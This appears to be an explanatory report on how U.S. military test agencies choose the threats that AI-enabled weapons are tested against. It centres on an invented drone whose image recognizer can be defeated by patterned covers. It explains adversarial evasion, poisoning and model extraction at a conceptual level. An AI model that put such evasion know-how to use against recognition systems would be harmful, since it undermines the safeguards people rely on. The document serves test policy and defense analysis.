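# Which adversary military AI is tested against: threat-representative assumptions in defense test and evaluation

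## How military systems are tested and why the choice of enemy matters

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out, before buying a weapon in quantity, whether it performs as its makers promised and whether ordinary troops can fight with it. A radar that tracks an airliner may lose a bomber that jams it, so someone has to decide what the enemy in the test will do. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that decision harder because an opponent can sometimes design an attack around the way a particular system reaches its outputs. The United States publishes its main rules for test and evaluation, so its practice is the easiest to examine.

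### Three kinds of test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes developmental, operational and live fire testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Developmental testing comes first, when contractors and government engineers try out parts, prototypes and software and report what they find to the designers while the design can still change. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets policy for this stage. The Department of Defense (DoD) guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends measuring early how people and machines work together, partly to avoid costly rework. A later DoD guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) lists adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, among the methods for developmental testing. GAO notes that test guidance is generally not binding,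 so program managers may choose not to follow it.

Operational testing has a different purpose, which is to learn whether a weapon is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the part of federal law on the armed forces, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions, together with the evaluation of the results. The weapon tested has to match the production version. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal statutes, simulation alone does not count, and the contractor's employees may not run the test. Each military department has an independent agency that runs these tests, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. These agencies report to the head of their service, so the people who manage a program do not evaluate it.

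Under the DoD (2024) instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, the initial operational test for a major program comes before the decision on full-rate production. Follow-on tests can come later, when the system, its mission or the threat has changed. DoD wants a more dynamic program of follow-on tests for AI-enabled systems and wherever enemy tactics change quickly.

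In a live fire test, testers shoot at the system or with it. The statute requiring these tests dates from 1986 and is written in terms of shells and armor. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, a realistic survivability test means firing "munitions likely to be encountered in combat" at a system loaded with fuel and explosives as it would be in battle, with the main emphasis on casualties among its users. A vehicle or weapon covered by the statute may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until testers have finished and the Secretary of Defense has reported to Congress. The Secretary can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

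The 2024 instruction goes beyond munitions by adding non-kinetic threats, which include cyberattack, lasers, high-power microwaves and other attacks through the electromagnetic spectrum. The old word "likely" still matters because deciding which threats are likely requires a judgment about the enemy. That judgment is fairly easy to make for armor, because an army can list the anti-tank rounds that exist, obtain some and fire them. Testers cannot collect the patterns that might fool an image recognizer in the same way, because most of those patterns will not exist until somebody sets out to make one.

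### The operational test office and the decision to buy

The operational test office, formally the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational and live fire testing for the whole Defense Department. Congress created it in 1983. A letter from Senator Warren's office to the Secretary of Defense (2026) attributes that decision to scandals over poor operational testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun's test failures.

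The service agencies run the operational tests. The operational test office writes the rules for them and, for programs on its oversight list, approves the overall test strategy and the plan for each operational and live fire test. DoD's instruction bars any such test from starting before that approval. For a major program, the Director also sets how many units the service must buy for operational testing, under authority from the U.S. Code. The office's staff then analyze the test data separately from the test agency, and the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense, the congressional defense committees and the official who will decide on production.

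To protect the Director's independence, the law requires that the Director come from civilian life, be confirmed by the Senate and not answer to the officials who buy weapons. The law also keeps the Director out of developmental testing, except to give advice. The office can use developmental results when it evaluates a weapon, but other officials decide which attacks the developmental testers try.

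GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, and that the office had deep staff cuts. The office has also removed its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The rules have so far stayed in place through the reorganization; the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no revision of the 2024 instruction through April 2026.

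The decision to produce or field a weapon belongs to a different official, the milestone decision authority. For major programs, the U.S. Code ordinarily gives that role to the acquisition executive of the service concerned. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace its program executive officers, and Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes the Secretary describing each as the "single accountable official". Test reports inform the decision to buy but do not settle it. Their readers were not on the range, have many other programs to think about, and will act on a word such as "effective", which in a test report means "effective against the opponent in this test".

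### Decision rules learned from data

The operational test office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems alongside the instruction. The manual counts a system as AI-enabled if it operates "in whole or in part" using AI (DoD, 2024). An aircraft with conventional engines, radios and flight controls qualifies if one piece of its software, such as the one that sorts images, uses AI.

For a tester, such a system differs from conventional software in where its decision rules come from. In conventional software, a programmer writes rules that another programmer can read. An AI model of the kind the manual mainly covers gets its rules from examples. Developers assemble many thousands of images labeled "launcher" or "no launcher", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers don't give the model a definition of a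 launcher. If the launchers in the training images usually stand on bare concrete, the model may come to depend on the concrete, because the training procedure favors anything that gets the labels right. A person who knows what a launcher is for looks for the missile tube and the truck underneath it, so an alteration that leaves both in plain view can defeat the model without fooling a person. DoD states more generally that such models often depend heavily on operating conditions, in ways that are difficult to anticipate.

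A simplified example shows why a deliberate alteration is so much worse than an accidental one. Suppose a recognizer multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a one-million-pixel picture by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the products, and reports a launcher when the total exceeds a threshold. If sensor noise randomly moves each pixel one unit up or down, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 1. If someone who knows the weights moves each pixel one unit in whichever direction lowers the total, the changes add up, and the total drops by 1,000. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a person would see no difference between the two pictures.

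Real recognizers are more complex than simple sums. An enemy who can only drape cloth over a vehicle controls a small part of the image and does not choose the lighting or viewing angle. These limits reduce the advantage of a designed alteration over a random one. A test can measure how much of that advantage remains only if it includes a designed alteration.

The manual requires live fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include four types of attack. Poisoning is tampering with the data used to train or check a model so that the model is flawed. Evasion is changing a model's sensor input so that it gives a wrong output. Interrogation is querying a model to learn from its answers. Extraction is copying a model or recovering information about the data used to build it.

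DoD's glossary defines extraction more broadly, as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which would include a good deal of ordinary office software. The sense given above is the usual one in computer security, and it describes an attack. The four types of attack can also aid one another, because an enemy who has queried a model, or extracted a copy, knows much more about which evasion attack will work.

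### One drone and several enemies

In an invented example, a reconnaissance drone carries an image recognizer that looks for mobile missile launchers and reports their positions. The service will accept the drone if the recognizer finds at least 80 percent of the launchers (recall) and at least 80 percent of its reports are correct (precision). Testers park 50 launchers on a range and fly the drone over them.

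The enemy in this test could leave the launchers in the open, hide them under camouflage nets, or set out 50 inflatable decoys among them. It could also cover each launcher with a patterned sheet that its engineers designed to defeat this particular recognizer. Nets and decoys are old methods that also work on human observers. The patterned sheet would look odd to a human analyst, but the analyst would easily recognize the launcher underneath. The drone and the figures below are invented.

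| Enemy in the test | Launchers found, of 50 | False reports | Recall | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers in the open | 47 | 3 | 94% | 94% | Pass |
| Camouflage nets | 41 | 4 | 82% | 91% | Pass |
| 50 inflatable decoys | 46 | 33 | 92% | 58% | Fail |
| Patterned covers | 6 | 3 | 12% | 67% | Fail |

Every row uses the same recognizer and the same pass mark. Only the enemy differs, and that changes the verdict that goes to the milestone decision authority and to Congress.

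Testing against a mix of enemies does not solve the problem. Suppose the testers put nets on most of the 50 launchers and patterned covers on a few. The drone passes with one cover, at an expected recall of 80.6 percent, but fails with two, at 79.2 percent. The testers cannot work out the right number of covers by studying the drone, because it depends on what the enemy will do. Either number is hard to justify, since an enemy who discovers that the covers work has no obvious reason to stop at two.

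The enemy uses nets, decoys and patterned covers to change what the model senses and so get a wrong output. On a plain reading, each is an evasion attack, so a test plan that requires evasion testing could refer to any of them. A tester could test the model against nets alone and, if it passed, mark the evasion requirement as met.

It is also unclear which test would include the patterned cover. Developmental testers may try one if the program manager has followed the guidance. Operational testers will meet one only if the approved scenario includes it. Live fire testers have to include evasion, but the live fire statute chiefly concerns systems with features that protect their users, and this drone has nobody aboard. The Secretary of Defense could designate it anyway. DoD's instruction is broader than the statute and applies live fire testing to any operationally critical system that can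 destroy, weaken or mislead forces or disrupt missions. A drone that finds targets for other weapons arguably fits that description, though a program manager with a tight schedule could argue that it doesn't.

Testers need not always pick the most dangerous enemy they can imagine. Designing the patterned cover takes time, skill, access to the recognizer or a good imitation of it, and a material that still works when seen from the drone's altitude. If no real enemy can manage that, testing against patterned covers could keep a useful drone away from troops whose opponents have only nets. But leaving the covers out of the test when a real enemy can make them risks approving a drone that cheap printed cloth can fool. The right choice depends on facts about the enemy that testers mostly do not have first-hand.

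In the United States, the enemy in a test is supposed to be threat-representative, meaning that it is based on what intelligence agencies assess about actual opponents. Can such a test represent an opponent who knows the design of an AI-enabled system and optimizes attacks against it, or does relying on intelligence limit testers to tactics that someone has already observed?

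## What "threat-representative" means

American testers describe a suitable test enemy as "threat-representative", but the current rules do not define the term. In its advice to programs on writing test plans, DOT&E (2012), the Department of Defense's operational test office, applied the term to a credible stand-in for an enemy weapon. The glossary of the department's 2024 instruction on operational and live fire testing defines kinetic and non-kinetic threats but not "threat-representative". The department instead uses "operationally representative" and several other phrases that set different standards.

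Those phrases were still in force in September 2026, according to *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions from the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense).

### The official wordings

Under the 2024 instruction, a threat is operationally representative if the system "may" encounter it in real operations, which is a low bar. If analysts saw a 30 percent chance that the reconnaissance drone from the earlier example would ever encounter launchers under patterned covers, the covers would qualify.

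The requirement for the initial operational test is narrower, calling for operationally representative threats that the system "is expected to encounter in operations". Few people would say they expect something with a 30 percent chance of happening, so this wording does not require the test to include the covers. The broader "may" in the definition makes no difference here, because anything testers expect is also something that may happen.

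The Department of Defense also defines "operationally relevant" conditions as those a unit should expect, such as terrain, climate and opposing forces, and adds "critical and stressing conditions". The addition helps a tester who wants a tough enemy, since a condition can be stressing without being common. The general rules on operational testing call for threats that are both representative and relevant, but in the paragraph on the initial operational test, "relevant" describes the environment and the threats need only be representative. A tester could argue that the environment includes opposing forces, so the threats must be relevant too, but a program manager who wants an easier test can still cite the narrower wording.

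Other passages require operational testing to cover threats expected within the program's life cycle. Program managers must build intelligence needs into the test strategy, with a focus on "emerging or future projected threats". The mission-based risk assessment, the structured analysis used to decide which vulnerabilities and attack scenarios a test will cover, must consider current and future enemy capabilities.

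For live fire tests, the United States Code and the 2024 instruction both call for what is "likely to be encountered in combat", but neither defines "likely". The Code allows substitute munitions with a similar capability, which have to do roughly what the real ones do. The instruction allows "accredited surrogates", which have to pass an official procedure, so what qualifies depends a good deal on who sets the criteria.

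Likelihood is an awkward standard when the possible losses differ so much. In the drone example, nets reduce recall by 12 points and covers reduce it by 82. Even if the enemy is certain to use nets and only 30 percent likely to use covers, the expected loss from covers is about 25 points, twice the loss from nets. A test limited to likely threats would still leave out the covers.

The Department of Defense's companion manual to the instruction, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), comes closer to dealing with this. It requires operational testers, where applicable, to represent the adversaries' "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". Testers could include covers as the most dangerous course of action without estimating how likely they are.

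The difficulty is the word "validated". A validated threat is ordinarily one that an authorized intelligence organization has approved for use in acquisition and testing. If the approved courses of action for the drone's opponents are nets and decoys, the most dangerous validated course of action is one of those two, and a test against it satisfies the manual even though covers would do far more damage. The glossaries define validation only for models and simulations, not for courses of action.

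Most of these wordings set a minimum. The live fire statute, for example, does not stop testers from adding an unlikely attack. But the United States Code also requires the tested system's own funds to pay for the required tests, which gives a program manager a reason to treat the minimum as the whole requirement. For programs on its oversight list, the operational test office can refuse to approve a plan it finds inadequate, but it would have to base its argument on wordings that can be read in more than one way.

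### Four readings

The official phrases fit four different ideas of what a test enemy may do.

| Reading | What the test enemy may do | Wording that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed tactics | What someone has already seen an opponent do | "Validated" courses of action, if analysts validate only what they have seen |
| Assessed capabilities | What analysts judge that opponents can do now | "Likely to be encountered in combat"; "expected to encounter" |
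| Projected capabilities | What analysts forecast that opponents will be able to do while the system is in service | "Emerging or future projected threats"; threats within the program's life cycle |
| Feasible attacks | Anything an opponent could do with the means available, whether or not anyone has forecast it | Threats the system "may" encounter; "critical and stressing conditions" |

No rule limits testers to observed tactics, but "threat-representative" gets read that way partly because analysts can most easily approve a description of something that has happened. The vocabulary also encourages this reading, since the Department of Defense manual defines tactics, techniques and procedures as "patterns of behavior" that make up a standard way of operating. An attack invented for one occasion is not a pattern, so a plan that describes the enemy through its standard tactics will tend to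 miss it.

Assessed capabilities include things an opponent could do but has not done. An army with 200 inflatable decoys in storage has a decoy capability even if it has never used one. "Expected" and "likely" fit this reading reasonably well, although a cautious analyst might not call something likely until it has happened somewhere.

Projected capabilities have the most support in the text, and the idea is older than the 2024 rules. In 2012, DOT&E set the goal of matching the "envisioned threat", based on intelligence assessments. Its guidebook included a sample threat summary for an invented aircraft called Dakota, written almost entirely in the future tense. According to the summary, most regional powers "will field" camouflage, deception and other equipment meant to defeat sensors. It also covered a weapon that nobody had built, noting that a few advanced countries were exploring high-energy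 lasers, which could lead to weapons and eventually spread.

The case for testing against feasible attacks rests on scattered passages, some of them strong. The Department of Defense manual says operational testers are to use "known and newly discovered" vulnerabilities to try to degrade critical functions while users carry out a mission. An attack chosen this way starts from a flaw in the system, so it need not be one an enemy has tried. The manual also gives the test team "freedom of exploration" in cyber tests, within safety and legal limits, but has no equivalent sentence for attacks on sensor inputs.

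The narrower readings mostly fall within the broader ones, since an opponent who has done something can usually do it again, and whatever an opponent can do is feasible. But testers need different experts for different readings. Intelligence analysts can best say what opponents have done, can do or will probably be able to do. The engineers who built the drone's recognizer are more likely to know what would defeat it, though they may know nothing about the opponent.

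### Objects and choosers

Testers need a stand-in for the enemy whichever reading they adopt, and it can be faithful in two separate ways. The DOT&E guidebook gives an example of each.

One example concerns Sea Shark, an invented ship-launched missile that has to shoot down anti-ship missiles. The most common enemy missile cruises at Mach 1.5, accelerates to Mach 1.8 once its radar locks onto a ship, and can descend from 50 feet to 25. The available stand-in flies at a fairly constant Mach 1.6 and no lower than 40 feet. Because it is too slow and too high in the last part of the attack, the guidebook requires a new stand-in for an adequate test, and the program manager is to pay for ten of them. The current stand-in lacks fidelity to an object, because it doesn't behave as the real missile would in the same conditions. Testers can see this without knowing anything about enemy commanders.

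The other example is a test of a ship's sonar. The test ship faces submarines "executing validated threat tactics", whose crews have orders to pursue and attack a naval strike group aggressively and may attack the test ship first if they can. A submarine could sound exactly like the enemy's and still be a poor opponent if its crew sailed in a straight line. The test crew therefore needs to make the choices a real enemy would make with the same aims, knowledge and means.

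Under the sonar plan, the submarine crew must both attack aggressively and execute validated tactics, and these orders can conflict. Suppose the crew finds during the test that the sonar loses them whenever they pass beneath a merchant ship. Attacking aggressively would mean using that trick again, but executing validated tactics might mean ignoring it if no intelligence report mentions it. The example includes no rule for which order prevails.

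Using realistic threat weapons in a test does not ensure that the test represents how an adversary would decide to use them. In the Sea Shark example, the test range cannot launch and track several targets at once, which limits the size of the raid. A real commander would consider the ship's defenses when deciding how many missiles to fire. The guidebook treats this as a test limitation, to be covered by simulation until the Navy upgrades the range.

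A patterned cover used in a test can be accurate because it matches one the enemy has, or because it was chosen the way the enemy would choose it. Suppose analysts photograph an enemy's cover and testers copy it exactly. If the drone's developers then retrain the recognizer and the pattern stops working, the enemy's engineers would design another, but the testers' copy would still have the old pattern. Some electronic warfare equipment, called closed-loop emulators, does react to what the system under test does, but it reacts in preset ways and doesn't design new attacks.

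### How testers approve a stand-in

The Department of Defense approves models and simulations, including models of threats and physical stand-ins for them, in three steps. Verification checks whether the model or stand-in matches its specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for that use.

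For Sea Shark, engineers would first verify that the new target flies as its designers specified. They would then validate it by comparing its speed, altitude, radar reflection and heat with intelligence data on the real missile. Finally, the operational test agency would accredit it for this test. Under the 2012 guidance, the service made the comparison and wrote a validation report, which the operational test office had to approve. Today the operational test agencies accredit models used to judge operational effectiveness, live fire organizations accredit those used to judge survivability and lethality, and the operational test office reviews the plans. According to the Department of Defense manual, the live fire working group asks the appropriate intelligence organization to help set the criteria for accrediting threat surrogates.

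The current rules require validation to include a statistical estimate of the model's uncertainty, and they limit accreditation to the intended evaluation and range of conditions. A target accredited for low-altitude attacks would need further work before testers could use it to represent a diving attack. Simulation results can't replace required live data until the simulation is accredited, unless the operational test office grants a waiver.

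All of this suits physical objects such as missiles. The real missile exists, or somebody has good data on its design. Its top speed and heat signature do not depend on which ship it attacks, and an engineer can measure how much the stand-in differs on each. The stand-in passes if the difference is small enough for the purpose.

The procedure works poorly for a patterned cover designed for the test. Testers can verify the cover by comparing the printed cloth with the design. To validate it, they must compare it with a real enemy cover, and before the drone enters service no enemy has had a reason to make one against it. If analysts have obtained a cover made to defeat some other recognizer, a faithful copy could pass validation but have no effect on this drone. A cover that does defeat this drone might fail validation because it resembles nothing on record.

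Testers could instead validate the people who choose the attack. They would compare a test team's skills, time, materials and access with those of the opponent, and then let the team design any attack it likes. The Department of Defense manual already does part of this for cyber testing by requiring teams that attack the department's networks to be certified by the National Security Agency. This certification does not establish that a team resembles a particular opponent, because a very good team could be harder to beat than any real enemy and an overworked one could be easier.

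Even a well-matched team has to work within a test plan. The plan must describe the threats the team will portray, including their validation and accreditation "as applicable", and list the conditions and objectives for each planned technique, so it can't include techniques the team invents during the test. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the test lead may add to an approved operational test after consulting the agency's commander. For systems on the oversight list, the operational test office must also agree, but if its on-site representatives can't be reached in time, the lead may go ahead and inform them afterwards. The team can therefore portray an enemy who learns during the test, but someone has to approve each new technique.

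### The drone's three enemies

Nets and decoys belong in the drone's test under all four readings, because armies have long used both. The drone currently fails against 50 decoys, so it fails the test under every reading. If its developers train the recognizer on pictures of decoys until it passes against them, and it still passes against nets, the verdict will then depend on the patterned covers.

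If a test includes only observed tactics, it excludes covers designed to defeat this drone, because no enemy has faced the drone yet. Analysts may have seen covers used against another army's recognizer, but whether that counts depends on how broadly they describe what they saw. "Patterned covers against image recognizers" would be an observed tactic, but a particular pattern that works on this recognizer would not.

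Analysts can credit an opponent with an assessed capability if it has the means, even without a precedent. They can estimate its stock of nets and decoys much as they estimate its stock of tanks. For covers, they have to judge whether the opponent has the skills, materials and access needed to make them, which it may have even if it has never made one. The usual format of a test plan makes this judgment hard to include. A sample table of threat systems in the DOT&E guidebook, for example, allots six BRDM scout cars, four BMP infantry vehicles and five tanks to the initial operational test. Decoys could easily be added to such a table by number, but it has no obvious place for an opponent's engineering skill.

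Considering projected capabilities makes the covers easier to include. If the drone will serve for 15 years, an opponent will probably recover a crashed one, so an analyst can forecast covers without evidence that anyone is making them today. The exact pattern is harder to forecast because the developers will retrain the recognizer several times in those years. The Department of Defense manual partly addresses this problem by advising that risk assessments consider "categories or families of threats" when analysts lack details of a specific one. Testers could design a cover against the current recognizer and treat it as a sample of the family. The program's intelligence report, called the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, would still have to describe threats broadly enough to include covers.

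If the standard is feasible attacks, testers include the covers as soon as engineers make one that works from the drone's altitude, even if no intelligence report has mentioned them. But this reading needs a limit, because an enemy with unlimited money could rebuild every launcher to look like a bus. Testers could set a budget of, say, five engineers, three months, one captured drone and cloth that a commercial printer can produce, and then fly the drone against the best cover the team can make. Analysts would still help define the enemy by estimating how many engineers the opponent has and whether it could get hold of a drone, but the team would find the attack.

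## How an intelligence assessment becomes a test condition

A patterned cover is used on the test range only if several offices each include it in their own documents. An intelligence center assesses the threat, testers turn that assessment into attack scenarios, and a master plan allocates money to some of those scenarios. The table shows who handles the main documents for a large program on the operational test office's oversight list.

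| Document | Who writes it | Who checks or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| VOLT report | An intelligence production center | The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), for certain major programs |
| Critical intelligence parameters | The program office, with its intelligence analyst | Production centers monitor them |
| Technology targeting risk assessment | The military department's counterintelligence organization | DIA for certain major programs, production centers for others |
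| Mission-based risk assessment | The program's integrated test team | Later test results confirm or correct it |
| Test master plan | The program manager and the integrated test team | The operational test office |
| Test plan | The operational test agency or a live fire organization | The operational test office |

The integrated test team is a working group that the program manager sets up to plan testing across the life of the program.

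### The threat report

The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes the VOLT report as the "authoritative threat assessment tailored for one specific program". Its writers draw partly on DIA's library of threat modules, choosing the relevant ones and explaining how each applies to the program. For the reconnaissance drone, they would presumably use whatever the library has on camouflage and decoys. They would include patterned covers only if a module already describes attacks on image recognizers or if somebody asks for them to be added.

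Testers can ask for a threat to be included through the threat steering group, which forms before the assessment is written. The group includes the program office, the intelligence center, testers and the program's own intelligence analyst, and it identifies the system's critical functions and the threats to them. The engineers who know what fools the recognizer attend only if the program office sends them. The guidebook does not specify how much evidence the group needs before it can call a threat relevant. A tester who brings published experiments with patterned cloth might persuade the analyst, or the analyst might reply that no intelligence report connects any opponent with such cloth.

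The Department of Defense's governing instruction, *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), requires programs to focus on the threat at least ten years after initial operational capability, when a first unit can use the system. If the drone reaches that point in 2030 and serves for 15 years, the minimum runs to 2040 and leaves out the last five years of service. A Space Force rule issued by the Department of the Air Force calls for an assessment at initial capability and through the expected life of the requirement. AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, a page on a popular acquisition website, describes the report as covering likely threats at initial capability. A program manager who relied on that description would stop at 2030, ten years short of the instruction's minimum.

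Programs can also wait a long time for a report. The guidebook describes the defense intelligence organizations as "task-saturated", with more demand for intelligence than they can meet. Where no timely report exists, the program's analyst can write a tailored assessment from finished intelligence, unfinished reporting and open sources. That may be the quickest way to get patterned covers into an assessment, because much of the research on fooling image recognizers is public. But nobody has validated such an assessment, and the rule on operational testing calls for the enemy's most dangerous validated course of action, so the analyst's paper could persuade the testers to include covers but would not oblige them to.

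### Thresholds that would endanger the program

A critical intelligence parameter is an enemy capability, or a threshold of capability, that could allow a foreign system to defeat the American system's mission. For an aircraft, one parameter might be the range at which an enemy radar can detect the plane. The program office proposes the parameters with its analyst's help, and intelligence centers then watch for signs that an opponent has crossed one. The parameters are included in the program's VOLT page in the DIA library. The Department of Defense guidebook advises programs to consider future threats as well as current ones when choosing parameters.

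A parameter for the patterned cover is easy to calculate, although it is hard to monitor. Suppose an opponent has 200 launchers and puts patterned covers on some and nets on the rest. The drone finds 12 percent of the launchers under covers and 82 percent of those under nets, and it must find at least 80 percent overall. It would find just over 80 percent if the opponent used five covers and just under 80 percent with six, so the parameter is six covers.

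But an analyst cannot tell from a satellite photograph of six sheets of patterned cloth whether the pattern fools the recognizer. Someone has to test it on the recognizer, which the program office has and the intelligence center may not. The threshold also changes whenever the developers retrain the recognizer. A radar's detection range depends on the aircraft too, but a software update does not change the aircraft's shape.

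The program could choose a parameter that analysts can observe, such as whether an opponent flies its own drones over vehicles covered in patterned cloth. Such flights would suggest that someone is designing patterns and checking them from the air. They would not prove that the cloth defeats the American recognizer, but they should be enough reason to include covers in the next round of test planning.

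When an opponent crosses a parameter, the 2020 instruction requires the program manager to convene the Configuration Steering Board, a senior panel that reviews changes to a program. The Department of Defense wants services to anticipate the change and fund upgrades before the opponent crosses the parameter. The instruction does not require a new test at this point. One would have to result from the risk assessment, which the integrated test team must update whenever the threat changes.

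### What an opponent might steal or take apart

The VOLT report deals mainly with what opponents can do, while the technology targeting risk assessment covers what they may try to obtain. The assessment estimates, country by country, the risk to a program's critical information, its advanced technologies, and the laboratories, factories and test ranges involved. An opponent who obtains the recognizer's weights or training images can design and check a cover on a computer before printing any cloth. The assessment is therefore an obvious source for the test's assumptions about what the opponent knows of the American design.

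Several things can keep an assessment from becoming a test condition. The assessment is mandatory only for programs that have identified "critical program information", which is roughly anything that would make the United States lose its advantage if a foreign power controlled it. A program that installs a commercial recognizer might conclude that it has none. The assessment is also due at Milestone A, an early decision point, perhaps years before anyone trains the version of the recognizer that will fly.

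A matrix in the Department of Defense guidebook shows which intelligence products support which acquisition documents. It links the targeting assessment only to the program protection plan. The matrix does not link critical intelligence parameters directly to the test master plan, although testers can find them on the VOLT page.

The protection plan is mostly about keeping secrets. Under the 2020 instruction, its planning against tampering must also draw on an analysis of how the program could lose critical information through reverse engineering. For the drone, that analysis would cover what an opponent could recover after a crash. The engineers might respond by encrypting the recognizer or making it erase itself.

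Testers can still use this work, because the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) says the protection plan "affects the focus and scope" of testing. If the plan lists theft as likely, testers have a reason to design covers with full access to the recognizer. If it describes strong protections, a program manager can argue that no opponent will ever have that access and that covers designed with it are unrealistic. That argument assumes the protections work, which testers might reasonably want to check first.

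### The risk assessment and families of threats

The mission-based risk assessment is the first point at which experts on the adversary and experts on the system work on the same document. The integrated test team starts with the mission and breaks the system down into functions, software, data flows and known weaknesses. It adds intelligence on current and emerging threats and consults users, maintainers, developers and engineers. The team then produces attack scenarios and recommends what to fix and what to test. It must revise the assessment at each acquisition decision and throughout the system's service.

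This is probably the best chance for the patterned cover to become a test condition. An engineer can point out that the recognizer depends on texture, a user can add that launchers often sit under cloth anyway, and the team can write a scenario without waiting for a photograph of an enemy cover. The Department of Defense manual on master plans requires the assessment to consider threats unique to a system's AI components. But it also describes the assessment as covering the full spectrum of "expected" threats, so a skeptical team member could object that nobody expects covers yet.

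The engineers' contribution depends on the contract. The same manual requires contract terms that let testers obtain information about the data used to train AI components and the results of the contractor's own evaluations. The Department of Defense manual on survivability adds source code and design details to what a contract should make available. If the contracting officer leaves these terms out, the testers may have to buy the information later or study the recognizer from the outside, in which case they could know less about it than an opponent who had stolen a copy.

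The survivability manual also includes a table with examples of new places where a system might be open to attack. For AI, it directs the team to consider attacks such as data poisoning and to examine the system's exposure to "altered analytics". The table does not mention patterned covers or any other change to sensor input, though a separate manual on AI-enabled systems requires evasion testing.

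For the defense industrial base (contractors and their suppliers), the manual tells the team to characterize the risk that data "about and from" the system will be stolen, and to monitor breaches. Suppose intruders copy the drone's training images from a subcontractor. The team could then write a scenario in which the opponent trains an imitation recognizer on the stolen images and designs a cover against it. It could do so even if nobody had seen such a cover, because it would have evidence of the theft and could try the remaining engineering itself.

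Some opponents who could design a cover won't leave a trace like that. In those cases the team can use the survivability manual's clause on families of threats, which applies when details of a specific threat are missing. Missing intelligence about a particular cover therefore doesn't justify leaving covers out.

The word "should" in the clause lets the team choose whether to follow it. The clause also does not specify how broad a family is or which member should represent it. A team that defines the family as "patterns designed to defeat image recognizers" has to obtain or design such a pattern, while a team that defines it as "camouflage" can use nets, just as it could to satisfy the requirement for evasion testing. A sensible team would choose the member that degrades the system's performance most, among those an opponent could plausibly make, but the clause does not require this.

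### Paying for the enemy

A scenario gets its budget through the test master plan. The Department of Defense manual requires the plan to describe and justify the threats that the system will face in testing, citing the VOLT report "or equivalent threat intelligence products". The last phrase makes it easier to include the cover in testing, since testers could cite the analyst's tailored assessment if the VOLT report omits covers. The program and the operational test office would have to agree on whether an unvalidated document counts as equivalent.

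The 2020 instruction also applies the ten-year minimum to developmental and operational testing. It requires threat stand-ins in an operational test to be validated and accredited as accurate portrayals of enemy systems, which is hard to do for a cover that isn't modeled on an enemy one. The program has to include the expected cost of these stand-ins in the master plan.

For the drone, that means paying engineers to design patterns, printing cloth at full size, and flying extra sorties to test the patterns from altitude. None of this is expensive compared with a missile target, but the program has to find the money before the test, and testing cannot begin until the operational test office has approved the plan and its projected funding. If an engineer discovers a working pattern a month after approval, the natural time to add it is the next update to the plan, which comes with the next acquisition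 decision or a major change to the program. Adding it sooner would mean taking money from another test.

The manual requires the master plan to discuss the test program's limitations, including deficiencies in threat surrogates, along with proposed remedies and their cost. The plan should therefore list the omission of covers if the team considered them and could not afford them, but the omission would go unlisted if the team never considered covers or decided that nets were representative.

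### The Threat Resource Activity

The operational test office and DIA jointly run the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity, which they established in 2000 to connect intelligence analysts with testers. Its analysts, engineers, modelers and scientists advise on threat reports, help acquire foreign equipment, and lead the checks on how closely a stand-in used in testing matches the real threat.

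DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* reports that in fiscal 2025 the Activity managed 130 intelligence analysis projects and improved the capabilities of 77 new and emerging threats and targets for use in testing. It also took part in 14 efforts to validate threats for particular programs or services, and its cyber team gave DOT&E staff more than 75 briefings. These numbers are respectable, but they don't show how many programs asked for help and failed to get it, or how much of the work dealt with attacks on recognizers like the drone's.

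The Activity also maintains a database of more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment, along with information on about 3,380 threats. A planner who needs a surface-to-air missile, a torpedo or a tank can look up a stand-in for it. This convenience makes planners favor threats that already have an entry. The database could include nets and decoys, but not a pattern that the drone team's engineers have yet to design, although it could perhaps list a team able to design it.

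The Activity can also respond to requests that don't name a specific weapon. Army Futures Command needed a threat for upcoming tests of an autonomous transport vehicle. The Activity worked with the Center for Countermeasures, a test organization, which found a way to imitate an enemy using lasers to degrade the vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Degrading a sensor, as the DOT&E account describes, is quite different from designing an input to exploit a particular model. But it is still an attack on an autonomous machine's perception, and it came through the ordinary channel for requesting threats.

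The Activity's work on threat reports matters as much as its equipment. During fiscal 2025 its staff reviewed a classified VOLT report for one program on the oversight list, partly to address weaknesses introduced by AI, 5G and cloud computing. They also reviewed the report for the missile defense system, identified emerging threats, and passed the test office's concerns to the report's author. So testers can supply corrections to a finished VOLT report. If the drone's report had left out patterned covers, the testers could have used such a review to try to get them added.

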